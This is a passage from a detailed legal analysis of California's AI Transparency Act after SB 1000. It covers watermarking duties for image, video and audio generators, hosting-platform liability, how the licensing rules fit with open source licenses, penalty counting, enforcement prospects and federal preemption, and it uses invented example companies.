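The history of the clause gives this argument some support. The digest in the California Legislature's text of AB 853 shows that the old law applied the feasibility test to durability, so a mark had to be as hard to remove as was technically feasible. Under that wording, a weak mark could comply if nothing stronger was feasible. SB 1000 removed the qualification from the durability rule and put it in front of the whole duty. A developer could argue that legislators must have intended this change to have an effect, and that feasibility now determines whether any mark is required.

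The argument for requiring the best available mark is stronger, because "to the extent" refers to degree. Legislators who wanted an all-or-nothing rule could have written "if". Staff of the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection also read the bill this way. They wrote in June that marks must include the specified information only as far as technically feasible, which assumes that a mark missing some of it can still comply.

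The full excuse would also cover far more than downloadable models. The same staff wrote that watermarking "is in its infancy", and a screenshot can defeat a hosted system's marks too. If a developer had no duties whenever a perfect mark was impossible, Delta could stop marking pictures on its own servers, and the Act would require very little.

The rule for hosting websites is further evidence against a full excuse for downloadable systems. It forbids websites to offer downloadable systems that don't place the required marks, which makes little sense if those systems never have to place any. Courts generally try to avoid readings that leave a provision without effect. A full excuse would also defeat the purpose the Senate privacy committee's staff gave for removing the user threshold, which was to reach people who download and modify open-source systems.

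A court would therefore probably require the best available mark. Under this reading, a developer who has done everything technically possible has complied, even if a determined user can remove the mark, so the requirement doesn't make open-weight models illegal in California.

It does leave room for argument about how good the mark must be. A legislative finding in SB 1000 refers to information that is "resilient to common transformations", which suggests judging durability mainly by ordinary edits such as cropping and compression, not by what an expert can do to the weights. On that test, the unmodified Meta models do fairly well.

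Compliance is also difficult because the duty applies when a system creates content, so a picture made in 2029 with a model released in 2026 might have to meet the 2029 technical standard. The developer can replace the file on the download page but can't update copies on other people's computers. The sensible answer is that those copies only have to meet the standard in force when the model was released, though the Act doesn't specify this.

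Cost is a weaker excuse in California than in Europe. The EU's AI Act qualifies its marking duty by cost and the state of the art as well as by technical feasibility, according to *Watermarking* (Delbianco, Tohmé and Acciarri, 2026). SB 1000 mentions only feasibility. The cost may also be small for some models. Meta's researchers trained the mark into their autoregressive model in 50 hours of graphics-processor time, which would cost about $50 at $1 an hour. That excludes the work of building the marking networks, but Meta has published its code and model. A hobbyist with a different kind of model might have to build new networks, which takes much more skill and computing.

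European guidance also suggests what the best available mark might look like. The first draft of the EU's code of practice on marking proposed that developers of open-weight models encode a mark in the weights during training, according to JD Supra's *EU AI Act*. The final code calls for at least two methods in most cases, signed metadata and a watermark, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU Commission Publishes AI Transparency Code of Practice* (2026). Neither document binds a California court, but a prosecutor could cite them as evidence that such measures are feasible.

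Hobbyists who fine-tune a marked model inherit a mark that names the original developer, but the Act requires the name of the covered provider, which is probably now the hobbyist. Adding a second watermark can damage the first. When Meta's researchers did this, average bit accuracy fell by 7 to 8 percentage points for the diffusion model, but by less than one point for the autoregressive model. The Act doesn't specify whether the original developer's mark has to survive.

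### A checking tool for a model with no interface

The option to use someone else's checking tool requires a link in the system's user interface, but a file of weights has no interface. People usually load the file into a program that someone else wrote, and the hobbyist who made the weights doesn't control that program's interface.

Under a strict reading, the people who most need the cheaper option can't use it. The hobbyist would have to provide their own tool, and the feasibility clause doesn't apply to that duty. A court might treat the model's download page as its interface, since people find instructions for using the model there, but "user interface" normally means the part of a program that people operate.

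The simplest solution is for the hobbyist to include a short program that generates a picture and displays a link to the checking tool. Most people might ignore the program and use their favorite image software, but the system as released would have an interface with a conspicuous link.

The hobbyist could also publish the detector as a free program that runs on the user's own computer. People could use it without visiting a website, and the hobbyist would never receive their files. It is less clear whether opening a file in such a program counts as "uploading" it, and the hobbyist would still have to collect feedback.

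Either way, the tool must be able to read the model's watermark. A tool that reads only Content Credentials would find nothing in a picture whose only mark comes from the model's weights. Xue and colleagues assume that the developer keeps the detector private, but the Act requires a public tool, so their figures may overstate how durable a watermark would be in California. Limiting access to the tool can stop people from using it to test whether they have removed a watermark, but this is practical only if the tool runs on a server, not if people download it.

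### The rule for hosting websites

AB 853 added section 22757.3.2, which takes effect on January 1, 2027. It bars hosting platforms from knowingly offering any GenAI system that "does not place disclosures pursuant to Section 22757.3", as the California Legislature's text puts it. SB 1000 didn't amend this rule, but it greatly increased the number of models that the rule affects:

1. The hosting rule depends on the marks that section 22757.3 requires.
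2. Section 22757.3 requires marks only from covered providers.
3. Under the old definition, a covered provider's system had more than a million monthly users. A model with 3,000 users had no marks to place, so a website could probably host it freely.
4. SB 1000 deleted the threshold, so the maker of that model is now a covered provider, and the model must place marks as far as technically feasible.
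5. From January 1, a website that knows the model doesn't do so may not offer it for download.

Suppose a website hosts 10,000 image and audio models, 20 of which have more than a million users. If an employee costing $100 an hour takes half an hour to check each model, the work would have cost $1,000 under the old definition and would cost $500,000 under the new one. These figures are invented, but most models on a large site probably have fewer than a million users.

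On the more natural reading of "pursuant to", the hosting rule applies only where section 22757.3 requires a mark. Read literally, the rule could instead mean that AB 853 already banned websites from hosting unmarked models of every size, so SB 1000 changed nothing for them. The literal reading relies on the rule's reference to "a GenAI system", not a covered provider's system, and on the definition of a GenAI system, which never included a user threshold. But it would also ban text-only models, which place no marks because the Act doesn't require any.

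The rule therefore probably doesn't affect text-only models, exempt video games or, until 2029, assistive technology. It is as unclear for websites as it is for developers whether a small adapter counts as a GenAI system. If it doesn't, a website can host it without checking for marks. Old models are a bigger problem because the rule has no exception for them. If someone posted a voice model in 2023 and then abandoned it, the website may have to remove it if nobody is willing to add a mark.

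The rule also weakens the argument in WITNESS's letter that license termination is the only tool for stopping a licensee who has removed the marks from a system. From January, if the licensee posts the altered model on a public website, the website's operator will have to take it down once they know about it. The rule won't help if the licensee keeps the model private.

### What "knowingly" demands

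The Act doesn't define "knowingly". In California's Penal Code, the word requires knowledge of the relevant facts but not knowledge that the conduct is illegal. A court could borrow that meaning, although the Act is a civil law. To violate the Act, a website would then have to know that it hosts a particular model, that the model makes images, video or audio, and that the model's output lacks the required marks.

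| Situation | Does the website know? |
|---|---|
| It has never checked the model | Probably not |
| The developer's description advertises unmarked pictures, but no employee has read it | Uncertain |
| An automated scan finds no mark | Probably yes, if the scan could have recognized that model's mark |
| The Attorney General sends a notice with test results | Almost certainly yes |
| Managers avoid checking because they expect to find missing marks | Possibly yes, since courts sometimes treat deliberate ignorance as knowledge |

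This gives websites a reason not to test the models they host, since a site may have no duty to remove a model until it learns that the model doesn't comply. The licensing rules expressly relieve developers of any duty to monitor licensees, but the hosting rule has no similar sentence. A prosecutor might argue from this difference that hosting sites must investigate, but the argument is weak because a duty to investigate would leave the word "knowingly" with almost no purpose.

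Slater (2026), in *Supporting Openness & Safety*, argues that legal duties should reflect what a person knows and controls. The hosting rule partly meets this test because a website controls what it offers for download and is liable only for what it knows. But some of the facts are hard for it to learn. Slater also describes how legislators revised California's law on age checks in operating systems to exclude people who distribute software under licenses that let others copy, share and modify it. Section 22757.3.2 has no such exclusion.

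### Which websites are hosting platforms?

The definition is missing at least one word. In CalMatters' copy of the enacted text, it reads "model weights a generative artificial intelligence system by a resident of the state", with no "of" after "weights". SB 1000 reprinted this wording from AB 853.

The more important problem is that "by a resident" could describe either who downloads the system or who made it. Mayer Brown reworded the definition for its clients to refer to downloads by a California resident. LexBlog kept the original word order, which could also mean a system that a California resident created. On that reading, a website could offer unmarked models from Paris or Shanghai but not from San Diego. Mayer Brown's version makes much more sense, because the Act is meant to protect people in California wherever a system's developer lives.

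The names don't match either. The Act defines a "GenAI hosting platform", but section 22757.3.2 regulates a "GenAI system hosting platform". A court would almost certainly treat these as the same thing.

The definition of a hosting platform has no minimum size, so it covers a university's download page and a hobbyist's personal website as well as Hugging Face and GitHub. The hobbyist who posts the watercolor model on a personal website would be both a covered provider and a hosting platform. Unlike Hugging Face, the hobbyist could hardly claim not to know whether the model marks its pictures.

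### How websites might respond

A website could require an *attestation*, a statement from whoever uploads a model that it places the required marks. This would take little effort, and the upload form could also ask for a link to the checking tool. A false statement might protect the website until someone showed that it was false. But if a developer honestly answered "no", the site would know that the model doesn't place the marks and would have to remove it. Many developers would probably answer "no", since they may never have heard of SB 1000.

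Filtering would rely less on people's word. The website could run each image model, generate a few pictures and look for marks. But watermarks generally need matching detectors, so the site might reject a model only because the site lacked the right detector. It would also have to decide how to run the model, since a file of weights produces no Content Credentials unless another program adds them. A crude filter could hide every image, video and audio model that lacked an attestation, including many whose marks worked.

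The bluntest response would be geoblocking, or refusing downloads from certain places. The Act probably doesn't cover a system that Californians can't reach, so blocking the state could relieve both the website and the developer of their duties, as long as the model wasn't available there some other way. But Californian researchers and artists would lose access to models that people in other states could still download.

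Large websites will probably begin by adding a question to the upload form and removing models when someone sends a credible complaint. The word "knowingly" makes this approach fairly safe, and the provision that counts each day as a separate violation doesn't list hosting platforms. A small university site with no legal staff might be more cautious and take its image models down.

Neither Hugging Face nor GitHub appears to have announced how it will comply with section 22757.3.2. Both joined the coalition that lobbied on SB 1000 in the summer, but GitHub's post about that campaign covers only license revocation, not the hosting rule. In the post, GitHub asks California to follow the EU's code of practice, under which GitHub says open-source developers need only tell downstream users about good practice in their documentation. That would help developers with their licensing duties, but websites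 would still have no guidance on what to do with a model that has no mark.

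## Do the licensing rules conflict with open source licenses?

The enacted rules probably don't conflict with open source licenses, which let anyone use, change and share software. A developer who learns that a licensee has removed the marks can send a notice and leave the license in place. Versions of the rules before August 21, 2026 didn't allow this and conflicted with at least some open source licenses.

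### From revocation to notice

Under SB 942, a developer who learned that a licensee had disabled the hidden marks had 96 hours to revoke the license, and the licensee then had to stop using the system. The law firm Morgan Lewis' summary, *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative* (August 2026), describes this rule, which was then in force.

The drafts that CalMatters collected show how the rule changed:

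| Version | What the license had to contain | What the developer had to do on discovering a violation |
|---|---|---|
| SB 942 (2024) | A duty to keep the system able to add marks | Revoke the license within 96 hours |
| SB 1000, February 2026 | A duty to make sure the system includes provenance data | Revoke the license within 48 hours |
| SB 1000, June 9 | A duty to keep the system in compliance, and the developer's right to terminate | Terminate the licensee's authorization within 72 hours |
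| SB 1000, as enacted | Nothing, but the developer must tell licensees about their duties under the Act | Terminate the authorization or send a notice within 72 hours |

The June draft also broadened the clause, which had applied only when a licensee's changes left the system unable to add the required marks. It now applies whenever the changed system "no longer complies with this chapter", so removing the link to a checking tool might also trigger it.

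Staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wrote that the June changes would make the rules compatible with common licensing practices. A week after the committee's hearing, the coalition of GitHub and three other companies argued that the rules were still incompatible with open source.

### Can a developer take back an open source license?

According to GitHub's summary, the coalition argues that open source licenses are "perpetual and irrevocable", which is why people can safely build on each other's code. If the original developer could withdraw permission, every project that had reused the code would be at risk. Slater similarly says that everyone who has downloaded widely used open source software keeps that permission, even if the developer changes their mind.

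The wording of three common licenses mostly supports the coalition:

| License | Can the developer end it? | Can a licensee delete the marking code? |
|---|---|---|
| MIT | The text doesn't specify | Yes, licensees may "modify" the software |
| Apache 2.0 | No, the copyright license is "perpetual" and "irrevocable" | Yes, licensees may prepare "Derivative Works" |
| GPLv3 | Only if the licensee breaks its conditions | Yes, if any version they share follows the GPL's conditions |

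The coalition's claim is strongest for Apache 2.0. If a company with two million users had released an image model under that license and learned in August 2026 that a licensee had deleted the marking code, the Act would have required the company to revoke the license, even though Apache 2.0 licenses are irrevocable.

The claim is less certain for the MIT License, whose text contains neither "perpetual" nor "irrevocable". Developers generally treat the license as permanent, but a court would have to look beyond its wording to agree.

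### Kühn's defense of the June draft

Bradley Kühn of the Software Freedom Conservancy, a nonprofit that supports free and open source software, published a reply on July 3. The Conservancy also offered supporters a template letter to Senator Becker, *California AI Transparency Act amendment under consideration in SB 1000*, which accuses the companies of "purposely misunderstanding" open source licensing.

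Kühn first argued that the dispute was moot because no widely used generative AI system is close to open source. The app on a user's device usually just sends requests to secret software on a company's server. Kühn also noted that GitHub hadn't named any system whose distribution the law would prevent.

This describes most commercial chatbots well, but the Act's marking duties apply to images, video and audio, and many image models are available for download. Black Forest Labs, one of the coalition's members, released its FLUX.1 [schnell] image model under Apache 2.0 in 2024. The license contains the same promise even if, as Kühn could argue, weights aren't truly open source when the developer keeps the training data secret.

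Kühn has a better argument about permissive licenses, which impose few conditions on people who share the software. Kühn accepted that licenses such as MIT are irrevocable but pointed out that they let a distributor add its own terms. A company could therefore release a model under MIT with an added term that lets it terminate the license of anyone who removes the marks.

That would work for a new model whose developer owns all the rights. It wouldn't help with copies that people already hold under plain MIT or Apache 2.0, because the developer can't add a condition to permission it has already given. A hobbyist who fine-tunes someone else's Apache 2.0 model can set different terms for the modified version, but can't revoke the permission that the original developer gave everyone.

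Adding the term might also stop the license from being open source. Someone who replied to the Software Freedom Conservancy on social media argued that the June draft required restrictions that the Open Source Definition, a widely used set of criteria for such licenses, does not permit. The definition requires a license to allow modifications, and the June draft required a license that the developer could terminate because of certain modifications. Kühn was right that a developer could write a license that complied with the June draft, but the commenter was probably right that it wouldn't be open source.

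### Does the GPL already solve the problem?

The GPL is a *copyleft* license, which means that anyone who shares a modified version must give recipients the same freedoms. The license ends automatically when a licensee breaks its conditions. Kühn argued that the June draft fit this model well and improved on SB 942 by replacing "revoke" with "terminate", the word the GPL uses. WITNESS agreed, and cited the GPL's termination rule when it asked legislators to keep the June provision.

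The commenter's answer is convincing. Open source licenses let people change the code, so a licensee who deletes the marking code hasn't broken the license. A developer who terminated the license anyway would breach it. The GPL ends when someone violates its own terms, for example by distributing a program while refusing to share its source code, and violating a California labelling law doesn't violate those terms.

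Kühn tried to connect the Act and the GPL through section 12 of GPLv3, which covers people who can't satisfy both the license and another legal obligation. The section says "you may not convey it at all", meaning they must stop distributing the software. Kühn concluded that if the Act and the GPL ever conflicted, everyone from the original company to its last licensee would have to stop.

This is a weak defense of the June draft. Section 12 restricts people who received the software under the GPL, and a company that owns all the rights in its model doesn't need a GPL license to distribute it. Even where the section applies, it resolves the conflict by prohibiting distribution, which is close to what the coalition feared.

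The June draft would also have required terms that don't fit easily into GPLv3, which bars "further restrictions" on recipients except for a short list in section 7, such as terms on warranties, trademarks and credit to authors. The list doesn't include a right to terminate the license of someone who removes a watermark. Kühn suggested that if a court found a conflict, an addition to section 7 could fix it, but that would probably require a new version of the GPL.

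*SB 1000 Everyone Is a Covered Provider Now*, the engineer's blog post from August, agreed with Kühn about most of the mechanics. The engineer thought the June draft was less alarming than critics claimed because it applied only to "identifiable" licensees and didn't require monitoring, but objected that the draft's duty to stop sharing the system assumed a developer could cut off a whole chain of recipients. GPLv3 supports this objection, because terminating one person's license doesn't end the licenses of people who got copies from that person.

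### The enacted procedure

The August 21 amendments avoid most of these problems because the developer no longer has to change or end the license. The duty to restore the marks comes from the Act itself. An open source license gives permission to copy and change software, but it doesn't exempt anyone from other laws. For example, someone who downloads open source software for flying drones still has to obey aviation rules.

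Suppose Delta Pictures licenses its image generator, Delta Paint, to Harbor Posters, another invented company:

| Date | What happens | Rule in section 22757.3(b) |
|---|---|---|
| Monday, January 4, 2027 | Delta grants the license and tells Harbor about its duties under the Act | Paragraph (1) |
| Monday, January 11 | Harbor deletes the marking code, but Delta doesn't know | No duty to monitor, under paragraph (5) |
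| Friday, January 15, 4 p.m. | A former Harbor employee shows Delta the altered code | The 72 hours begin |
| Monday, January 18, 10 a.m. | Delta emails a notice, six hours before its deadline, and Harbor receives it at once | Paragraph (2) |
| Friday, January 22, 10 a.m. | Harbor must by now have restored the marks or stopped using the system, and told Delta which it did | Paragraph (3) |
| After the deadline | If Harbor hasn't reported, or reports that it did neither, Delta must report it to the Attorney General | Paragraph (4) |

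Delta's notice must state that Harbor isn't complying and that Delta has to report Harbor to the Attorney General if Harbor doesn't act. The clause has no exception for weekends or holidays, and in this example Delta's deadline falls on Martin Luther King Jr. Day. If both companies used all their time, Harbor's deadline would come seven days after Delta's discovery.

The Act requires the Attorney General to create a way to receive reports like Delta's, but it doesn't set a deadline for doing so or for Delta to report. Delta should report promptly and keep copies of its messages.

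Delta doesn't have to check whether Harbor's answer is true. If Harbor falsely reports that it has restored the marks, Delta doesn't have to do anything more unless it learns that the report is false, which would probably start a new 72-hour period.

Delta could instead terminate Harbor's authorization, if its contract allows it. The June draft would have required the contract to reserve this right, but the enacted version doesn't, so Delta has to include that term itself.

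The enacted version also weakens termination. The June draft required a licensee to stop using the system after termination, but the enacted version requires only a licensee that "receives a notice" to fix the system or stop using it. If Delta terminates Harbor's license without sending such a notice, it may have to enforce its own contract or copyright to make Harbor stop. Delta wouldn't have to tell the Attorney General anything.

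### What a solo maintainer has to do

If the hobbyist with the watercolor model posts its weights in a public repository under Apache 2.0, the hobbyist is probably a covered provider, and the people who download the model are licensees. The MIT license, for example, gives permission to "any person obtaining a copy". Such wording counts against the blog post author's view that someone who publishes weights under a permissive license has no licensees "in the relevant sense".

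The hobbyist has to notify licensees "when it provides the license". In a repository, this happens whenever someone downloads the model, so the notice should be on the download page and in a file that comes with the weights. It could be short:

> This model adds a hidden mark to its images. California Business and Professions Code section 22757.3 may require you to keep that mark working. If the maintainer notifies you that your version does not comply, you must fix it or stop using and sharing it, and tell the maintainer which you did within 96 hours. If you publish your own version, you may have further duties under the same law.

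The Act doesn't require anyone to sign or acknowledge the notice. A court could decide that a file nobody opens isn't sufficient notice, but the hobbyist can't send individual notices without knowing who is downloading the model.

The hobbyist should keep this text separate from the license terms. Under Apache 2.0, it can go in the optional NOTICE file, whose contents are informational and don't change the license. With a GPL model, a statement that the law may require the mark is only information, but a license term against removing the mark would probably be a "further restriction".

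The hobbyist has no duty to search for *forks*, which are separate copies that other people modify. The duty to act begins only when the hobbyist "knows" that an "identifiable" licensee has made the system noncompliant, and the Act doesn't define either word.

| Who altered the model | Is the person identifiable? |
|---|---|
| A company with a fork under its own name | Almost certainly yes |
| Someone with a pseudonymous account that accepts messages | Probably yes, since the hobbyist can send a notice |
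| Someone with a pseudonymous account and no way to contact them | Uncertain |
| Someone who uploaded an anonymous copy to a file-sharing site | Probably not |
| The unknown maker of an unmarked picture on social media | Almost certainly not |

"Identifiable" could also include anyone whose name the hobbyist could discover with enough effort. That reading is hard to reconcile with paragraph (5), under which the hobbyist doesn't have to "monitor, investigate, or otherwise inquire" into what licensees do.

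Suppose a stranger files an issue (a public problem report) on the hobbyist's project page, saying that a fork no longer marks its pictures. If the report contains only the accusation and a link, the hobbyist probably doesn't know that it is true and doesn't have to investigate. If it shows the exact lines of marking code that the fork's owner deleted, the hobbyist probably knows as soon as they read it. The 72 hours run from "discovering" the change, so they probably don't start while the report sits unread during a two-week vacation. Deliberately ignoring a report with a clear title would be riskier.

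The safest response to a credible report is to send the notice within 72 hours of reading the report. The hobbyist can't revoke an Apache 2.0 license, so notice is the only practical option. The hobbyist could email the notice or post it as a comment on the fork. The fork's owner then has 96 hours from receiving it, but the hobbyist may never learn when the owner received it. If the owner doesn't answer, a careful hobbyist would wait at least 96 hours after sending the notice and then report the fork to the Attorney General.

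Most small projects can manage this work. If each credible report took half an hour to handle, 20 a year would take ten hours. A popular model with hundreds of forks could be more of a burden, particularly if someone harassed the maintainer by posting plausible reports on the issue page.

### Whose requests did the final text meet?

| Request | Who made it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the duty to revoke licenses | GitHub's coalition | Met, since termination is now optional |
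| Treat notice in documentation as sufficient | GitHub's coalition | Partly met, since known violations still require a separate notice |
| Keep mandatory termination | WITNESS | Not met |
| Require licensees' systems to update marks after minor edits | WITNESS | Not met |
| Put duties directly on licensees | TechNet | Partly met, since licensees must act after a notice |

The coalition got most of what it wanted. The Assembly's August floor analysis, in CalMatters' collection, describes the change as a "notice-and-cure" provision that accounts for "common digital licensing practices". The analysis doesn't attribute the change to the coalition, but the final text is much more consistent with GitHub's complaint than with Kühn's defense of the June draft.

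WITNESS did not get the mandatory termination it wanted, but the final text partly addresses its concern that people who remove marks would face no consequences. A licensee who ignores a notice violates the Act, even if an open source license permitted the change. Mandatory termination would have done little against someone with an irrevocable license. The notice procedure can at least bring that person to the Attorney General's attention, but only if the developer learns of the change and can identify who made it.

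## What happens to a small developer that does not comply?

A small developer that doesn't comply with the Act risks a penalty of $5,000 a day, although no official appears to have sued anyone under it yet. Only the Attorney General, a city attorney or a county counsel can sue for the penalty. If they win, the developer also pays their legal fees. For example, 200 hours of legal work at $500 an hour would add $100,000. The Act doesn't entitle a developer that wins to recover its own legal fees.

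Local enforcers could matter more than they seem to, because the Act does not limit city suits by population and California has more than 480 cities. The state's general Unfair Competition Law mostly limits such suits to cities with more than 750,000 people.

Morgan Lewis noted in August that the Act gives private individuals no right to sue. They might still be able to sue under the Unfair Competition Law, which lets people who lost money through an unlawful business practice seek an injunction or their money back. In *Rose v. Bank of America* (2013), the California Supreme Court allowed such a suit even though the underlying federal law no longer let private individuals sue. A developer that had paid to mark its pictures might try this against a competitor that hadn't, but it couldn't collect the $5,000 penalties.

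### Thirty days without marks

Suppose Delta Pictures goes 30 days without marking anything. Its 40,000 users make 400,000 pictures in that time. What Delta owes depends on what counts as a violation:

| What counts as a violation | Violations | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Each day without marks | 30 | $150,000 |
| Each day without marks, and each day without a checking tool | 60 | $300,000 |
| Each user who made an unmarked picture | 40,000 | $200 million |
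| Each unmarked picture | 400,000 | $2 billion |

Even the smallest figure is 1.3 times Delta's yearly revenue.

The text doesn't settle whether violations are counted by day or by image. According to the enacted version in CalMatters' collection, each day that a covered provider is in violation "shall be deemed a discrete violation". The natural reading is that a day of unmarked images is one violation, however many there are. If each image counted separately, the daily rule would add little for a generator that makes many images a day. But a prosecutor could argue that each unmarked image breaks the law because the Act requires a mark in "any" image. The prosecutor could also argue that the daily rule exists for failures that can't be counted in images, such as a missing checking tool.

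California courts have counted violations in different ways under older consumer laws. In *People v. Superior Court (Jayhill)* (1973), a case about door-to-door encyclopedia sales, the state Supreme Court counted one violation per person deceived, not per false statement. In *People v. Johnson & Johnson* (2022), an appeals court accepted a count based on individual misleading communications about pelvic mesh implants and upheld penalties of about $302 million.

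Those laws set a maximum penalty for each violation, so a judge who counted many violations could choose a small amount for each. The Act fixes the penalty at $5,000 per violation. This gives a court a good reason to count violations by day rather than by picture, since counting each picture would produce absurd totals that the court couldn't reduce by lowering the penalty per violation.

The constitution also limits penalties. In *Hale v. Morgan* (1978), a landlord owed a mandatory penalty of $100 a day for cutting off a tenant's utilities, which came to $17,300 after 173 days. The California Supreme Court held that the penalty was unconstitutionally excessive in that case. In *People ex rel. Lockyer v. R.J. Reynolds* (2005), the same court listed the defendant's ability to pay among the factors in deciding whether a fine is excessive. A court would almost certainly reject a $2 billion penalty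 against a three-person company, but it might uphold one of $150,000.

A developer that became a covered provider on September 30 and did nothing to comply had been in violation for 67 days by December 5. If each day counts as a separate violation, the penalty would be $335,000. California generally gives public officials one year to sue for a penalty, which would probably limit the penalty for each continuing failure to about $1.8 million.

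### Hosting platforms and false claims

The daily rule applies to covered providers, large online platforms and makers of capture devices, but not to hosting platforms. A website that knowingly offers an unmarked model after January 1, 2027 could therefore owe $5,000 once, even if it leaves the model up for months. A prosecutor would probably argue that each unmarked model is a separate violation, so a site with 20 of them would owe $100,000. The omission predates SB 1000, as the earlier text in Counsel Stack's *California § 22757.4* (2026) shows. The omission doesn't help hobbyists who host their own models, because the daily rule applies to them as covered providers.

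Licensees are also missing from the list. A company that ignores a developer's notice about removed marks might owe only $5,000, unless it has also made its altered system public and become a covered provider.

Falsely claiming that a system is mainly assistive technology carries a $50,000 penalty, and each day counts as a separate violation, so 30 days would cost $1.5 million. This penalty expires on January 1, 2029, but the ban on false claims will remain. The ordinary $5,000 penalty expressly excludes such claims, so the Act will no longer penalize them directly. To seek a penalty after that, a prosecutor would have to argue that a mark containing a false claim doesn't convey the required information, which is a separate violation.

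### What the Act leaves out

The Act gives a developer no grace period and no right to fix a violation before being sued. A licensee has 96 hours to act after the developer notifies it, but the developer gets no equivalent notice from the state. By contrast, California's law on website privacy policies gives an operator 30 days to post a missing policy after learning of the problem, and the state's main consumer privacy law allowed 30 days to fix violations until 2023.

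A hobbyist who violates the Act owes the same $5,000 a day as a trillion-dollar company. Unlike the Unfair Competition Law, the Act doesn't require judges to consider the defendant's assets and net worth when setting a penalty. In practice, prosecutors can decline to sue, or accept a smaller settlement from someone who can't pay.

Under SB 1000, a suit that an official filed before September 30, 2026 must end if it concerns something that is no longer a violation. For example, a suit filed on September 1 because a large provider didn't offer a visible label could not continue, but one over missing hidden marks could. This doesn't help newly covered developers, because they faced no earlier suits.

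### Enforcement so far

As of early December 2026, the Attorney General doesn't appear to have announced any lawsuit, settlement or guidance under the Act. The office also doesn't appear to have opened the channel that SB 1000 requires for developers' reports about licensees.

The office has been active on AI more generally, but its targets have been large, and neither its subpoena of OpenAI nor its lawsuit against the company concerns missing marks. It served the subpoena in late September over incidents involving OpenAI's models, and said it was also monitoring the wider industry's compliance with California law (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). It sued in November, mainly alleging that OpenAI had developed and tested advanced models without adequate safeguards (California Attorney General's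 Office, *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West*, 2026).

Other disclosure laws give a rough idea of how SB 1000 might be enforced. California's training-data law, AB 2013, is a close match because it also applies to developers of every size. Sokhansanj (2026) reported in *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)* that nobody had enforced it as of January, but this is weak evidence because the law had only taken effect that month.

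The privacy-policy law has a longer enforcement record. In 2012 the Attorney General's office began sending warnings to as many as 100 makers of mobile apps without privacy policies, starting with the most popular apps. If the office treats the AI Transparency Act the same way, it would probably send a small developer a letter before suing, and it would write to large companies first. Indicator's test of checking tools suggests that the office would have many large companies to warn.

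The enforcement of California's data broker law is the main reason for small firms to worry. In late 2024 and early 2025, the state's privacy agency pursued several little-known brokers that had failed to register, with fines of roughly $34,000 to $56,000 at $200 a day. One Florida company faced a $46,000 fine for registering 230 days late. At the AI Transparency Act's rate of $5,000 a day, the same delay would cost $1.15 million. But the privacy agency specializes in this work and can check a public register to find brokers that are missing from it, and the AI Transparency Act has no such register.

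Local officials are most likely to use the Act against a small developer whose system has done visible harm, and much less likely to pursue an obscure one whose system generates fantasy landscapes. In 2024 the San Francisco City Attorney sued the operators of 16 websites that made fake nudes of women and girls, including operators abroad. In a similar case today, officials could add a claim over missing marks, which would be easy to prove.

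The chance that a particular small developer faces a suit in the next year is therefore probably well below 5%. If the penalty were $150,000, a 5% chance of paying it would have an expected cost of $7,500, about half of Delta's lowest first-year compliance budget. A developer concerned only with money might take the risk. Noncompliance looks riskier for a developer with investors or business customers, who may ask for a written promise that it complies with the law.

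### Could federal law override the Act?

Federal law doesn't currently override the Act, and the leading bill in Congress probably wouldn't do so either.

President Trump's executive order of December 11, 2025 told the Justice Department to create a task force solely to challenge state AI laws. The Justice Department's *Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force* (2026), the memo that set it up, repeats the president's argument that 50 different sets of rules are especially hard on start-ups. But an executive order can't cancel a state law. *Inside the DOJ's New AI Litigation Task Force*, by the law firm Baker Botts, explains that the Commerce Department must refer a law to the task force, the Justice Department must sue, and a court must block the law. The order named only Colorado's AI law, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026). Colorado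 replaced that law in May, before any court had ruled.

In July the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a proposed statement that federal law implicitly overrides state laws like Colorado's where the two conflict. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, replied that the commission has no power to override state law, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). Even if the commission were right, it is hard to see how California's act would conflict with the federal ban on deceiving consumers, since a mark that truthfully names the generator does not deceive anyone.

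Congress could override the AI Transparency Act (SB 942). A draft House bill from June, the Great American AI Act, would have partly overridden SB 942 by name and had a federal agency write voluntary marking standards instead, according to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026). The same document criticizes AB 2013 for treating start-ups and open-source developers like the largest laboratories. SB 1000 has since made that criticism apply to the AI Transparency Act too, which gives supporters of federal preemption a better argument.

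The version introduced in July, the FRONTIER Act, is much narrower. It would override state rules on catastrophic risks from the most powerful models, such as California's SB 53, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office. Rules on marking pictures are a different subject. In November, Trahan proposed letting states keep rules that are more protective than the federal ones. Broadband Breakfast expects the question to move in January to a Democratic-majority House, where the bill is being rewritten along those lines. A small developer shouldn't postpone compliance in the hope that Congress will act soon.

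### Is a hidden mark compelled speech?

The First Amendment limits the government's power to make people say things, as well as its power to silence them. Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026), in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*, describe three tests that a court might apply to a law requiring disclosures:

| Test | When courts use it | What the state must show |
|---|---|---|
| Strict scrutiny | By default, when a law dictates what someone says | The law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest |
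| *Central Hudson* | Commercial speech | The law directly advances a substantial interest and isn't more extensive than necessary |
| *Zauderer* | Some factual disclosures by businesses | The disclosure is factual, uncontroversial, reasonably related to a substantial interest and not unduly burdensome |

Laws rarely survive the first test and usually survive the third.

The most relevant case is *xAI v. Bonta*, in which Elon Musk's AI company is challenging AB 2013. In March 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law while the case continued. He treated the disclosures as commercial speech because they help people compare AI products, but he applied *Central Hudson* rather than the easier test and warned that xAI had "a distinct possibility of prevailing on the merits". xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California. The Attorney General told the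 court in July that the disclosures were "classic commercial speech", according to MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026). The court does not appear to have ruled by early December.

A challenger to the AI Transparency Act could argue that its marks are even less commercial than the disclosures under AB 2013. Those disclosures appear on a company's website, where customers can use them to choose a product. A mark goes inside a picture that may be someone's art or political satire, and it mostly informs strangers who aren't buying anything. The argument is strongest for the hobbyist with the watercolor model, who gives it away, so there is no commercial transaction to regulate. The hobbyist may also want to stay anonymous, and the US Supreme Court protected anonymous political leaflets in *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995). SB 1000 made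 this challenge more plausible because the old threshold had kept most such people out of the Act.

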